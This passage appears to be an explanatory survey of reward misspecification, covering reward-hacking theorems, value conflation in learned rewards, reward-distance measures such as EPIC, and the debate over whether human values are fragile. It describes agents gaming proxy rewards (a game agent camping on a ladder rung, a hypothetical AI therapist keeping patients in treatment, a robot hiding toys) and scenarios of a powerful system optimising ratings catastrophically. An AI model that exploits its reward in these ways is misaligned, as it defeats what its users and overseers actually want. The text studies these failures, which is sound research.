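They call a reward function *trivial* on a set of policies if it gives all of them the same return, and call two reward functions *equivalent* if they rank the policies in the same order. Their main theorem is that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on it are equivalent. A set contains an open set if it includes at least one policy along with all policies whose action probabilities are slightly different. The set of all policies meets this condition. So do the set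 of all policies whose return is within some margin of the best and the set of nearly deterministic policies, so the theorem still applies when only those policies are considered.

In the cleaning robot example from the first section, all three rooms are truly worth 1 point, but the proxy gives the kitchen 0. This error is harmless as long as each plan either includes a room or leaves it out. But suppose the robot can also toss a coin to decide whether to clean a room. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. Tossing a coin and cleaning just the attic if it lands heads earns 0.5 on average under both. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the pair is hackable.

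The theorem holds because returns are linear in visit counts. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Its return is a weighted sum of these coordinates, with the rewards as weights, so all policies with a given true return lie on a flat surface, and so do all policies with a given proxy return. One surface of each kind passes through every policy in the open set. If the two surfaces differ, they divide the space around the policy into four wedges, and in one of these the true return is lower and the proxy return higher than at the policy itself. The open set includes some policies in that wedge, and moving to one of them is reward hacking. Hacking is impossible only if the two surfaces coincide and both returns rise on the same side. Because a linear function has the same slope everywhere, two reward functions that meet this condition at one policy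 rank all policies the same way.

With a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies of a small environment, the wedge may be empty. Skalse and colleagues' second theorem states that, in this case, every reward function has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. To find one, they gradually change the true reward function into its opposite. The ranking of the policies must change along the way, and because returns change continuously, two policies must tie before they can swap places. The reward function at the first such tie is the proxy. For the cleaning robot, we can lower the kitchen's reward from 1 to 0 without reversing any pair of deterministic plans. At 0, cleaning the kitchen ties with doing nothing, and below 0 the robot does better by leaving it dirty.

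*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem. The original version required only that at least two policies in the set have different visit counts. Suppose the set contains only two policies and the true reward ranks one above the other. A proxy that agrees with this ranking is equivalent to the true reward, one that reverses it is hackable, and one that ties the two policies is trivial, so the proxy guaranteed by the theorem does not exist. The same happens whenever the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line, because every reward function then ranks the policies in one direction along the line, in the other direction, or not at all. The corrected theorem excludes this case. The paper calls the oversight minor, and the correction does not affect the first theorem.

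The second theorem guarantees that some imperfect proxy is safe, but not that a designer's chosen proxy is. The room for error can also be narrow. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states and two actions, which allow four deterministic policies. For every ranking of these policies that a reward function could produce, only two of the six pairs could be made to tie without making all four policies tie.

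### What hackability leaves open

A pair is hackable if a loss is possible, but Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The loss may be tiny, and an agent may never find the policy that causes it.

A proxy with the uniform error from the start of this section, within 0.01 of the true reward everywhere, is nearly always hackable, because it would have to rank every policy correctly to be unhackable. But when such a proxy ranks two policies in the wrong order, their true returns differ by less than 2 out of a possible 100. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later definitions of hackability could ignore such small reversals, or measure how many pairs of policies a proxy misorders and how likely an agent is to encounter them.

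The experimental evidence that Skalse and colleagues cite is mixed. Pan and colleagues built imperfect proxies by hand for several environments, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable and therefore not safe to optimise. Their theorem implies that these functions are almost certainly hackable, but showing that they are unsafe to optimise also requires evidence about the size and likelihood of the losses, which the theorem does not provide. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the theorem. They advise using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting and checking the policy before deploying it.

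Even with an exact reward function, an agent can lose a lot because of small errors elsewhere. Many agents plan with a *world model*, which predicts the results of their actions, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that errors in it can also reverse the order of policies. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step it stays switched on, with future points discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. At each step it must press either a green button, which is safe, or a red one, which has a 1% chance of switching it off for good. If the robot's model has the buttons the wrong way round, it will press red every time. It will then earn 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50 points, instead of 100, even though the model's probabilities are never off by more than 0.01. With an error of 0.01 in the reward instead, it would have lost at most 2 points. Errors in the world model accumulate over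 time because one wrong move can affect everything after it.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an error that may seem less contrived than one in a single state out of a million. People often mistake instrumental goals for terminal ones. A *terminal goal* is something a person wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something they want because it leads to something else. The two are easy to tell apart in chess, where protecting the queen is instrumental because only winning counts in the end. But if someone orders vegetables instead of ice cream, an observer cannot tell whether they like vegetables or dislike them and want to stay healthy.

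Marklund and colleagues analyse an example with three states, which we can describe as a robot that looks after a cupboard. On most days the cupboard is in order and the reward is 0. Each day there is a 1 in 50 chance that it gets untidy enough for the robot to sort it. The robot first has to empty it onto the floor, which annoys the owners and has a reward of −1. The next day it can either put everything back, which has a reward of 20 and restores the cupboard to order, or leave everything on the floor, which has a reward of −1 each day.

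A robot that always finishes the job repeats a cycle that averages 52 days: 50 days of waiting, one with the floor covered and one with a freshly sorted cupboard. It earns 19 points per cycle, or about 0.37 per day.

Now suppose the owners encourage the robot to get started by giving it 1 point for emptying the cupboard, a twentieth of the reward for the finished job. Under this proxy reward, a full cycle earns 21 points in 52 days, or about 0.40 per day, while leaving everything on the floor earns 1 point every day. The robot will therefore empty the cupboard once and never put anything back. Its true reward will be −1 per day, the lowest possible in the long run.

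The robot gets stuck when the proxy reward for a covered floor exceeds 20/51, or about 0.39. In general, if the final reward is M and the daily chance of starting a job is p, the threshold is pM/(1 + p). This formula follows from a condition in the appendix to the longer version that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy released in 2025. If the proxy gives M/20 for the intermediate step, the robot gets stuck when p is below 1/19.

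This result is consistent with the bound for uniform errors. The robot can collect the 20-point reward only once in 52 days, so it can earn an average of only 0.37 points per day. The proxy's error of 2 points in one state is large by comparison. Designers should therefore compare a reward error with the average reward the agent can get, not with the largest reward on offer.

Marklund and colleagues also state a more general result about this example. Its central notion is the *value* of a state, meaning how much future reward a person can expect from there if the agent acts as well as possible. In the cupboard example, a covered floor is worth about 18.3 points more than a cupboard in order, because the reward of 20 is just one step away. A freshly sorted cupboard is worth about 19.6 more. A proxy *conflates* reward and value to degree β if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

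(1 − β) × reward + β × value

For any fixed β above 0, the agent gets the worst possible outcome if M is large enough and p is small enough. With the numbers above, a mixture of 92% reward and 8% value is enough to leave the floor covered forever.

Reward shaping avoids this problem because the agent gains points when it enters a promising state and loses them when it leaves. Owners who only reward an intermediate step don't subtract the points afterward.

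Standard methods of reward learning can make the same mistake. Suppose annotators compare pairs of very short clips, each showing one step from the same starting state. A sensible annotator prefers the clip that ends in the more promising state. But the learning algorithm assumes that annotators add up only the rewards they see in the clip, so it treats the promise of the final state as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant. In the cupboard example, a covered floor would get almost as much reward as a sorted cupboard. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value. More data would not correct this, because the error comes from the assumption about how people choose. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes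 one remedy, which is to assume that people add the value of the clip's final state to its rewards, and to learn both functions from their choices.

Two features of the environment make it sensitive to this error:

- The agent cannot visit the states with high reward often.
- The agent can often visit some states with high value whose own reward is well below average.

Both are present in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder to get a key. Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play it using a learned reward function. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because it could collect the learned reward for that rung indefinitely, while finishing the level would have ended the game and stopped all further reward. Hand-written rewards can fail in this way too. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer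 to a goal, and it learned to ride in circles around the goal without arriving.

Marklund and colleagues imagine a more serious case, in which an AI therapist treats people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists ask such patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward function learned from transcripts might give points for each short success. Since a cured patient leaves, the AI therapist would score best by having patients repeat the one-minute exercise forever.

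They prove their theorem only for the three-state example, not for environments with the two features in general. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too narrow for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. Still, the examples are evidence against the hope that errors in learned rewards are random. People naturally approve of progress, so the error tends to occur in the states where an agent can get stuck.

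### Low training error and high regret

Engineers usually judge a reward model by its average error on data similar to its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and colleagues, explains that a low error on such data does not guarantee low regret, because optimisation moves the agent into situations that the training data barely covered. This causes an *error-regret mismatch*, where the reward model has a low test error but the agent trained with it performs badly.

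We can see how this works by asking what average error would be low enough. Suppose the average error on the data is δ, and every state makes up at least a share d of the data. The error in any single state can then be at most δ/d, because a larger one would by itself push the average above δ. Putting this into the bound for uniform errors gives

regret ≤ 2δ/[d(1 − γ)]

A sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret, but how low it has to be depends on how rare the rarest state is in the data. If the data cover a million states evenly, each state's share, d, is one in a million. The average error then has to be below one in a hundred million to guarantee a regret of at most 2 out of 100. If the data leave out a state, no average error is low enough to guarantee this.

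Real data cover some situations far more often than others. Suppose engineers record a household robot that follows its owners' habits, and ask people to compare the recordings. Nearly all of the recordings show ordinary tidying, and perhaps one in a million shows the robot hiding toys under the sofa. A reward model that judges ordinary tidying perfectly but gives hiding toys a reward of 1 instead of 0 has an average error of about one in a million. The engineers then train a new policy against this model. If the policy hides toys at every opportunity, hiding toys becomes most of what the robot does. The reward model has not changed, but its average error on the robot's new behaviour is close to 1.

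This also explains why the loss can appear late. While a policy still resembles the behaviour in the data, the reward model is accurate, and the proxy return and true return rise together. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Ibarz and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues in which both returns rose at first, so an early check would have found nothing wrong. The true return then suddenly collapsed while the proxy return kept rising.

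A large loss is not inevitable. The bound describes the worst case, in which the whole error is in one rare state that the agent can reach and exploit. A model that has learned from similar states may also score a rare state correctly. But engineers cannot determine which case they are in by testing on the original data, because it contains few examples of the rare states.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

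Researchers need a better way to tell how close a learned reward function is to the true one, because the average difference between them is a poor guide to regret. That average can be small for a dangerous proxy, as in the example with a million states. It can also be large for a proxy that has the same best policy as the true reward. The shaped reward function that gave the robot 10 points for making a mess is one such proxy, and it differs from the true reward by 5 points on average over the four possible moves.

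*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), by Gleave and colleagues, introduced a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that avoids the second problem. It has two steps. The first removes the effect of shaping by converting each reward function r into a standard form. As *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) writes it out, the standard form is

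C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

Here s, a and s′ are a particular state, action and next state, S and S′ are randomly drawn states, A is a randomly drawn action, and E stands for the average over these draws. The added terms cancel any potential function. With γ = 0.9 and both states of the room equally likely, the two functions from the previous section become identical:

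| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| messy to tidy | 1 | −8 | 0.5 |
| messy to messy | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| tidy to tidy | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| tidy to messy | 0 | 10 | −0.5 |

The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and turns it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation does not depend on scale or constant shifts, so doubling every reward or adding 3 to each leaves the distance unchanged. The distance is a *pseudometric*, which means that two different functions can be at distance 0. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this makes it suitable for recognising reward functions that have different values but the same best policies.

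Gleave and colleagues prove that the EPIC distance bounds the regret of the best policy for the proxy. In their experiments, the distance between a learned reward function and the true one also predicted how well policies trained on the learned function would perform, even in unseen environments.

But EPIC doesn't solve the problem of rare states. Suppose the true rewards of the million states are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the proxy again gives 1 to a single state that is worth 0. If EPIC draws all states equally often, the distance between the two functions is only about 0.002. The regret can still be about 90, so any bound proportional to the distance must multiply it by more than 40,000 to cover this case. The correlation EPIC uses is another kind of average, so it depends on how often the random draws include the states where the agent will spend its time.

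The random draws also combine states and actions freely, so they can include moves that never occur, such as a cup jumping from the table into a closed drawer. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that such moves fall outside a learned reward function's training data, where its values are inaccurate, and proposes an alternative that accounts for how the environment works. *STARC* (2023) sets out a general framework for measures of this kind and compares dozens of variants, some based on EPIC.

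The moves a measure should include depend on how designers will use the reward function, since a move that is impossible in one house may be possible in another. All these measures require the true reward function for comparison. Researchers have it in simulated tasks because they write it themselves, so they can test which learning methods tend to get close to it. Designers don't have the true reward function for what people actually want, so they can only measure how far their candidates are from one another.

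## Whether human values tolerate approximation

The results so far apply to any reward function, whether it concerns tidy rooms or everything people care about. Yudkowsky's thesis of value fragility is specifically about human values.

### Yudkowsky's argument

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it reliably preserve human morals in detail. They must also preserve what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards by which people criticise and improve their morals. He describes minds that have nearly all human values but lack one:

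- A mind without boredom finds one excellent experience and repeats it until the end of time.
- A mind that values enjoyable feelings, but not the things those feelings are about, feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either.
- A mind that values everything except conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

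Yudkowsky argues that even a superintelligent agent would not rewrite mistaken goals, because it chooses by the goals it already has. An agent that only wants paperclips picks whatever leads to the most paperclips, and it has no other goal that would count against this.

Yudkowsky argues that a mind can succeed without human boredom. An agent that never tries anything new misses better options, but he expects most agents to explore only while it is useful and then repeat the best option they have found. He attributes the human desire for a steady supply of novelty for its own sake to a peculiarity of our evolution. A reader of his later paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, objected that efficient optimisers do show boredom while much remains unexplored. Another reader asked whether that was like saying that they feel hunger whenever they need to eat to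 live. The objection does not undermine Yudkowsky's example, because this kind of exploration stops once there is nothing useful left to find.

Fragility is different from complexity, which concerns how long a description of human values would have to be. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article from a website about AI alignment, claims, for example, that one page of Python could not encode the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake. But the length of a description doesn't determine whether it can tolerate errors. A photograph takes millions of numbers to store and still looks right if a few are wrong, while a four-digit PIN with one wrong digit is useless. Yudkowsky therefore needs a separate argument for fragility, which consists mostly of his three imagined minds.

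In the short conference paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) argues that people can build an AI system with good effects, but not with a simple design. He recommends that the system learn human values in detail and use them as a starting point for further reflection, so his proposal doesn't require anyone to write down the exact function by hand.

Yudkowsky also leaves some room for error. He writes that more than one possible "single blow" would destroy all value, but not every one would. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the human qualities without which the future would lose most of its expected value. He adds that if an alien species had evolved just these three, we might want to be friends with it. This suggests that human values are very sensitive to some errors but can tolerate large differences elsewhere.

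### Leaving out a value or getting it slightly wrong

Katja Grace first objects that these examples all remove a whole component. She compares them to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A modern machine-learning system trained on many faces also has an imperfect idea of them, but the faces it generates mostly look like faces. She expects errors in learned values to be similarly mild. She also doubts that the mistakes one writer imagines in an hour are much evidence of what a hundred people could write in a hundred years.

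A small example shows how much this difference can matter. Suppose the value of a future depends only on its amount of novelty, n, and its amount of pleasure, p, and that limited resources require n² + p² ≤ 1. The table gives the share of the best possible value that remains after an agent has optimised the wrong function:

| True value | Agent ignores novelty | Agent gives pleasure double weight |
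|---|---|---|
| n + p | 71% | 95% |
| n × p | 0% | 94% |

In the second row, double weight means that the agent maximises n × p². Ignoring novelty loses less than a third of the value if the two components are added, but all of it if they are multiplied. Yudkowsky's account of boredom resembles multiplication, because no amount of pleasure makes up for endless repetition. But double weight loses only about 5% of the value in either row. Even if the agent maximises n × p¹⁰⁰, it still achieves about 20% of the best possible value.

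These numbers support Grace's view, but only for errors in weights. An agent might instead give novelty the right weight but misunderstand what novelty is. If it counts endless random static as new, it will produce static, and people will be as bored as if it had ignored novelty. A mostly correct concept can therefore fail as badly as a missing one if the agent finds an easy way to satisfy it that people would reject. One reader raised this objection to Grace's comparison with faces, pointing out that optimisers tend to find and exploit such errors.

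Her second objection is to the assumption that one AI system suddenly takes over the world and keeps its values forever. If AI systems instead gradually become a large part of society, and people can still modify and replace them, the outcome depends on how strongly the errors push the future off course and how quickly people can correct them. Grace points out that the world already contains corporations and political processes that do not share broad human values, as well as laws and social pressures that restrain them. She doesn't claim to know which effect would be stronger, and regards this as an empirical question that few people have studied. Even if the values did become permanent, she is not convinced that the result would be worthless, since it might be a wonderful world that falls short of the best one imaginable.

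### Fragile to what?

In a review of Grace's essay and the discussion below it, Alex Turner argues that many participants were debating different propositions. He describes value fragility as a measure of how much the final outcome, judged by human values, changes when somebody perturbs the goals of the agents that shape it. This depends on which perturbations we consider and on the *dynamics*, meaning everything else that determines how goals turn into outcomes.

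Two people might agree on exactly how a learned set of values differs from the true one and still disagree about whether value is fragile. Someone who expects a single superintelligent agent to maximise the learned values will call value fragile, while someone who expects many weaker systems under human supervision will not. Turner would rather ask separately which errors matter under given dynamics, which dynamics can withstand given errors, and what kinds of systems people will build.

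Turner also identifies a gap in the original thesis. If nothing steers the future towards human values, then nobody has optimised the future for them, but it could still have value. He suggests one way to fill the gap. Even a decent future for people requires resources, such as matter and energy, and agents with most other goals would do better by using those resources for something else. This argument works well for an agent that wants paperclips, but less well for one whose goals overlap heavily with ours, since it would use many of the resources as we would.

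John Wentworth agrees that fragility depends on context but thinks Turner's treatment of dynamics complicates the question. He would ask which measures of distance make human values fragile, and let each scenario determine the relevant measure. If one powerful AI system takes over, the measure probably depends on which situations that system represents as similar. Two outcomes that look alike to a person may be far apart in a neural network's representation, and vice versa. In an economy run by many AI-managed companies, outcomes with similar profits might count as close.

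Wentworth also offers a toy model. Take the best possible world and consider moving a small distance dᵢ away from it in each of several independent directions. Near the best point,

loss of value ≈ ½ Σᵢ λᵢdᵢ²

where λᵢ measures how much people care about direction i. If λ is 100, a move of 0.1 costs 0.5 units of value. If λ is 0.1, the same move costs 0.0005. Human values are fragile to errors that push the world in the first direction and robust to errors that push it in the second. Limits on what an agent can change also matter, because they may rule out the costly directions. Wentworth warns that the model has many problems. One is that it describes only small moves from the best world, while Yudkowsky's examples are far from it.

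Before offering this model, Wentworth had restated Turner's question as how close an agent comes to the best true value if it maximises a perturbed version of the true values. Turner agreed that this was basically what he meant. The two positions are compatible, and both imply that "value is fragile" is an incomplete claim until someone specifies the errors and the conditions under which an agent acts on them.

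### Approximation and generalisation

Yudkowsky has also argued that human raters make systematic errors, so a system that perfectly learned and maximised their ratings would kill the raters. Eli Tyre and John Wentworth discuss this claim in a written dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023). Tyre accepts that the ratings would contain errors, but he would expect a slightly wrong reward model to lose value where it is wrong, and asks why this would be catastrophic.

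Wentworth answers that a slightly wrong reward model would be fine if it were approximately right everywhere. He thinks the word "bias" is misleading because it suggests that ratings are only slightly off, when in many situations they are extremely far from what people want. He sees Goodhart's law as a problem of *generalisation* (how well a rule works outside the cases it came from) rather than approximation. The previous section's bound for uniform errors supports his first claim.

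Tyre offers a counterexample from his own life. At 20, he tried to maximise the pages he read per day, and began choosing lighter books. To him, this looks like a crude measure that failed, not a measure that worked in familiar cases and broke down in unusual ones. But Wentworth's description can fit this case too. Page counts may have been a reasonable guide among the books Tyre already read, but they were a bad guide to light books, which the target gave him a reason to choose.

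Wentworth's evidence that ratings can be far off comes mostly from the psychology of happiness. People rate an activity differently before, during and after it. By his rough estimate, queues took up 95% of a day at a theme park but only 30% of his memory of it. He also recalls findings that people greatly underestimate how much a long commute will affect their happiness and overestimate the lasting effect of a crippling injury. These errors are large but not lethal, and Wentworth compares mild optimisation of such ratings to the modern economy, which has made most people visibly well off but not as happy as one might expect.

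His lethal example is a powerful system that aims at whatever produces high ratings. It might have learned that a person gives a thumbs up or down to pictures of the world taken at certain places and times. It could then arrange those scenes perfectly and use the rest of the universe in whatever way helps it get high ratings. The ratings would be excellent, but almost everything outside the pictures could be lost.

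Tyre's strongest reply is that a range of values may be acceptable, not just one exact set. If designers show a system a trillion examples of happy and unhappy situations, it will not learn exactly what Tyre means by happiness, which is vague anyway, but the examples might rule out every error that matters. He would not object if the system created happy people as computer emulations, but he would be horrified if it created beings that acted happy without any conscious experience. The examples therefore need to distinguish conscious beings from unconscious ones, but they need not specify what people are made of.

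Wentworth concedes that a system really aimed at a roughly human concept of happiness might turn out alright, but he doubts that training on ratings would aim it at this concept. Whenever happiness and high ratings require different behavior in training, the system scores better by pursuing the ratings.

The dialogue weakens the third premise of the case against the search, which was that a reward function close to the true one leads to bad outcomes under strong optimisation. If "close" means close in every state, the premise is false, and nobody needs the exact function. But designers then have to ensure that the error is small even in states where they have no data. Tyre observes that nobody can predict what situations a much more capable AI system will make possible, so he needs a model that generalises approximately correctly nearly everywhere.

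That requirement may still be easier to meet than exactness. Wentworth allows larger errors in states that both functions rate very low, since an agent would avoid them anyway. A commenter on the dialogue describes another exception, in which the proxy is the sum of the true value and an independent error. If extremely high values are more common than extremely large errors, selecting outcomes with ever higher proxy scores will also yield ever higher true value, even though the errors have no upper limit. The commenter and Drake Thomas have proved theorems about such cases. Another reader objects that the error in a misspecified reward is unlikely to be independent of the true value, and the commenter agrees that independence is a very strong assumption.

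### Catastrophic proxies that pass a test

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. People assign a value f(x) to each state x of the world, and training gives an agent its own value function g. Before using the agent, researchers use some test to check that g is similar enough to f. Any function that passes the test counts as a proxy.

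In this model, an *optimiser* starts with a probability distribution p over states and changes it according to its power k. At k = 0, it leaves the distribution unchanged. As k grows, the expected value of g never falls, and in the limit all the probability lies on states with nearly the highest g. One such optimiser multiplies each state's probability by exp(k × g(x)) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

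In one of their examples, an agent controls two railway switches. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two arrangements in which one train turns, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but gives the crash a value of 1. If all four states start out equally likely, this optimiser has the following effect:

| Power k | Probability of a crash | Expected human value |
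|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

Cross and colleagues call g *η-catastrophic* for f if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution that covers all states,

limsup E[f(x)] ≤ η as k → ∞

In words, unlimited optimisation of g eventually brings the expected human value down to η or lower and keeps it there. If η is the lowest value that f takes anywhere, g is called simply *catastrophic*. This definition is demanding, because g is not catastrophic if some optimisers lead to disaster and others don't.

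In their first model, the world has N states, all values lie between 0 and 1, and the test requires that f and g differ on at most a share β of the states. If people consider no state perfect (worth exactly 1) and do not value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test if and only if β ≥ 1/N. An error on a single state can therefore be catastrophic, as in the railway example. A railway with 20 switches instead of two has about a million states, so the test would have to rule out an error rate of one in a million.

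If people do consider m states perfect, and their values take at least three levels, the threshold rises to (m + 1)/N. A catastrophic proxy then has to overrate at least one terrible state and underrate all m perfect states, because otherwise some optimiser could settle on a perfect one. With 10,000 perfect states in a million, a test that keeps disagreement at or below 1% excludes every catastrophic proxy. But a proxy that also gives the worst state a value of 1, and changes nothing else, passes even a very strict test. Although it isn't catastrophic by the definition, some optimisers of it will still end in the worst state.

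The second model describes the world by n numbers between 0 and 1, which could be the positions of atoms. The true value function f and the proxy g are both continuous and range from 0 to 1. The proxy passes the test if, for a state drawn from a given probability density, the probability that f and g differ by more than α is below β. Cross and colleagues prove that for every such f and all α and β between 0 and 1, however small, some catastrophic proxy passes. They construct g by adding a spike to f at its worst state, which makes that state the unique best one under g. The spike can be so narrow that sampled states almost never fall within it.

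Their third model comes closer to Grace's point, because the agent cares about everything people care about. Human value is a continuous function of several attributes and increases with each. The agent's value function also increases with each attribute but can weigh them differently. If the possible combinations of attributes are bounded, the worst outcome depends on the *Pareto frontier*, the combinations where no attribute can increase unless another decreases. An η-catastrophic proxy exists if and only if people value some point on the frontier at η or less.

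Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Serving as many meals as possible with no satisfaction is on the frontier, so it is the best outcome under some proxy that values both. A complete catastrophe requires an oddly shaped set of possibilities, in which some combination is better than each of the others on at least one attribute and worse on at least one. Wrong weights can therefore still cause only mild losses, as in the example of novelty and pleasure, but including every attribute does not guarantee that the losses will be mild.

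None of these theorems shows how often training would produce a catastrophic proxy. Cross and colleagues say that the function with the spike is not very natural, and that they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict. To calculate a probability, they would need a distribution over the functions training might produce. They considered one that favours simple functions, but under it the choice of programming language can make the probability of a given function arbitrarily large or small.

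The second theorem also reveals little about human values in particular, because it applies to every value function of the permitted kind, including one that rewards only warmth. It shows a weakness in the test, which checks the average error and can miss a narrow spike. A test that limited the error in every state would exclude the spike. Cross doubts that researchers could enforce such a test in practice, since a tiny local change in g can greatly increase its largest error.

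### Fragility and reflection

The search for an exact function also seems more urgent to those who assume that agents with slightly different desires and convictions would still disagree after careful reflection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes this assumption from value fragility, which he defines as the claim that if two value systems differ even slightly, a future intensely optimised for one will be worth little by the standards of the other.

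Each claim can be true without the other. If reflection leads people and AI systems with a wide range of starting points to the same values, designers only need to start an AI somewhere in that range, however fragile the final values are. Conversely, agents might never fully agree but still find each other's ideal futures nearly as good as their own.

If both claims are true, they also apply between people. Any two people's values differ at least slightly, so each person should expect a future fully optimised for the other's values to be almost worthless. Finding this implausible is a reason to doubt one of the claims, but a limited one, because nobody has seen another person's values optimised to an extreme.

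Carlsmith gives examples in which fragility fails or weakens. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied by a future full of them. An agent that gives some weight to what others want may leave them well off, especially if it can satisfy its own goals with few resources. He also thinks paperclips make fragility look too obvious, because valuing paperclips is not a slight departure from human values. If an AI system has a slightly odd idea of being helpful, harmless and honest, it is much less clear how much optimisation would make it behave radically differently from a system with the right idea. Like Turner, he treats the intensity of optimisation as a separate question, and he leaves open how much is needed for which differences in values.

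### Do language models already know what people value?

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that language models had changed this debate. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could answer questions about human values roughly as well as a person with above-average judgement. The part of the model that does this cannot be more complex than the whole model, which also contains a great deal of other knowledge. Barnett concluded that human values are probably less complex than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, had suggested. He also concluded that designers would have a usable description of those values before anyone builds a superintelligent system, and could use a language model's answers to specify that system's goal.

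The usual reply is that knowing human values is not the hard part. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser can know exactly what people want and still prefer paperclips. Wentworth likewise expects AI systems to form a roughly human concept of happiness even without labelled examples, and thinks the difficulty is getting a system to pursue it.

This reply answers a claim that Barnett does not make. He agrees that a superintelligent system would understand human values and that understanding them would not make it care about them. He argues that if designers could learn what people value only from a superintelligent system, they would learn it too late to train that system on it. A model that already judges well gives them a target now, although they still have to make another system pursue it. Barnett also says he is not disputing fragility. A system that shared every other human value but thought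 murder acceptable could still cause a catastrophe.

Barnett's evidence therefore bears on the fourth premise of the case against the search, that finding a good reward function is costly. It does much less to answer the third, about near misses. He describes GPT-4's judgements as robust to almost all non-adversarial perturbations that occur in practice. But an agent that searches for whatever a model rates highest acts as an adversary, because it will find the model's mistakes even if no one intends it to. Researchers cannot infer from correct answers to ordinary moral questions how the model would rate what such a search turns up. To find out, they would have to let a strong optimiser search for outcomes that the model rates highly, and then ask people to judge those outcomes.

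## How much information a safe reward function must carry

A large set of possible reward functions can take relatively few questions to search, although the case against the search starts from the size of that set. If an environment has 1,000 outcomes and each is either good or bad, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible reward functions, a number with 302 digits. A designer can identify the true one by answering 1,000 yes-or-no questions, one per outcome, because each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates. In general, finding one candidate among N takes about log₂ N well-chosen yes-or-no questions.

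By this method, the living room with 2²⁰ states needs about a million answers, which fit into 131 kilobytes. Far fewer are enough if outcomes share features. Suppose the owners care about only one of the 20 facts that describe the room, but the robot doesn't know which one, or whether they want it to be true or false. Six questions are then enough to identify the right one of the 40 candidates.

The effort the search takes therefore depends on how many separate judgements the designer has to make, and anyone arguing that it takes too much effort has to show that this number is large. Marklund and colleagues try to show this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*.

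### The designer's message

In the model, a designer has a true reward function r*, which gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. An outcome is a complete history, such as everything a coding agent will observe while it works for a company. The designer sends a message about r*, such as a set of choices between recordings, and the agent builds a proxy reward r̂ from it. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer must send the message before the agent learns about the environment and cannot correct it later.

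Marklund and colleagues measure how much the proxy r̂ reveals about r* by the *mutual information* between the two, I(r*; r̂). This is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other on average, in bits. A message of k bits cannot convey more than k bits of information, so k must be at least I(r*; r̂). If the message's length can vary with r*, its average length can be slightly below I(r*; r̂), but by at most about 23 bits when the mutual information is 4 million bits. The actual message may be much longer than this minimum.

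They define a catastrophe by comparing the agent with two baselines. An *uninformed policy* contains no information about the environment or about r*. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best expected true reward that any uninformed policy can achieve. It represents the world before anyone uses the AI system.

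An *uninformed reward function* contains no information about the environment or r* either, but here a highly capable agent maximises it. Marklund and colleagues expect such an agent to rearrange the world in pursuit of an arbitrary goal, and to get far worse results than a robot lying on the floor would. The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best expected true reward an agent can achieve by maximising an uninformed reward function, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of that reward. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where both are close to 0 and V₀ is much higher.

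An expected true reward below the *safety threshold*, V†, counts as catastrophic. The threshold can lie anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 to V₀. If it is close to V₀, even results only slightly worse than having no agent count as catastrophic.

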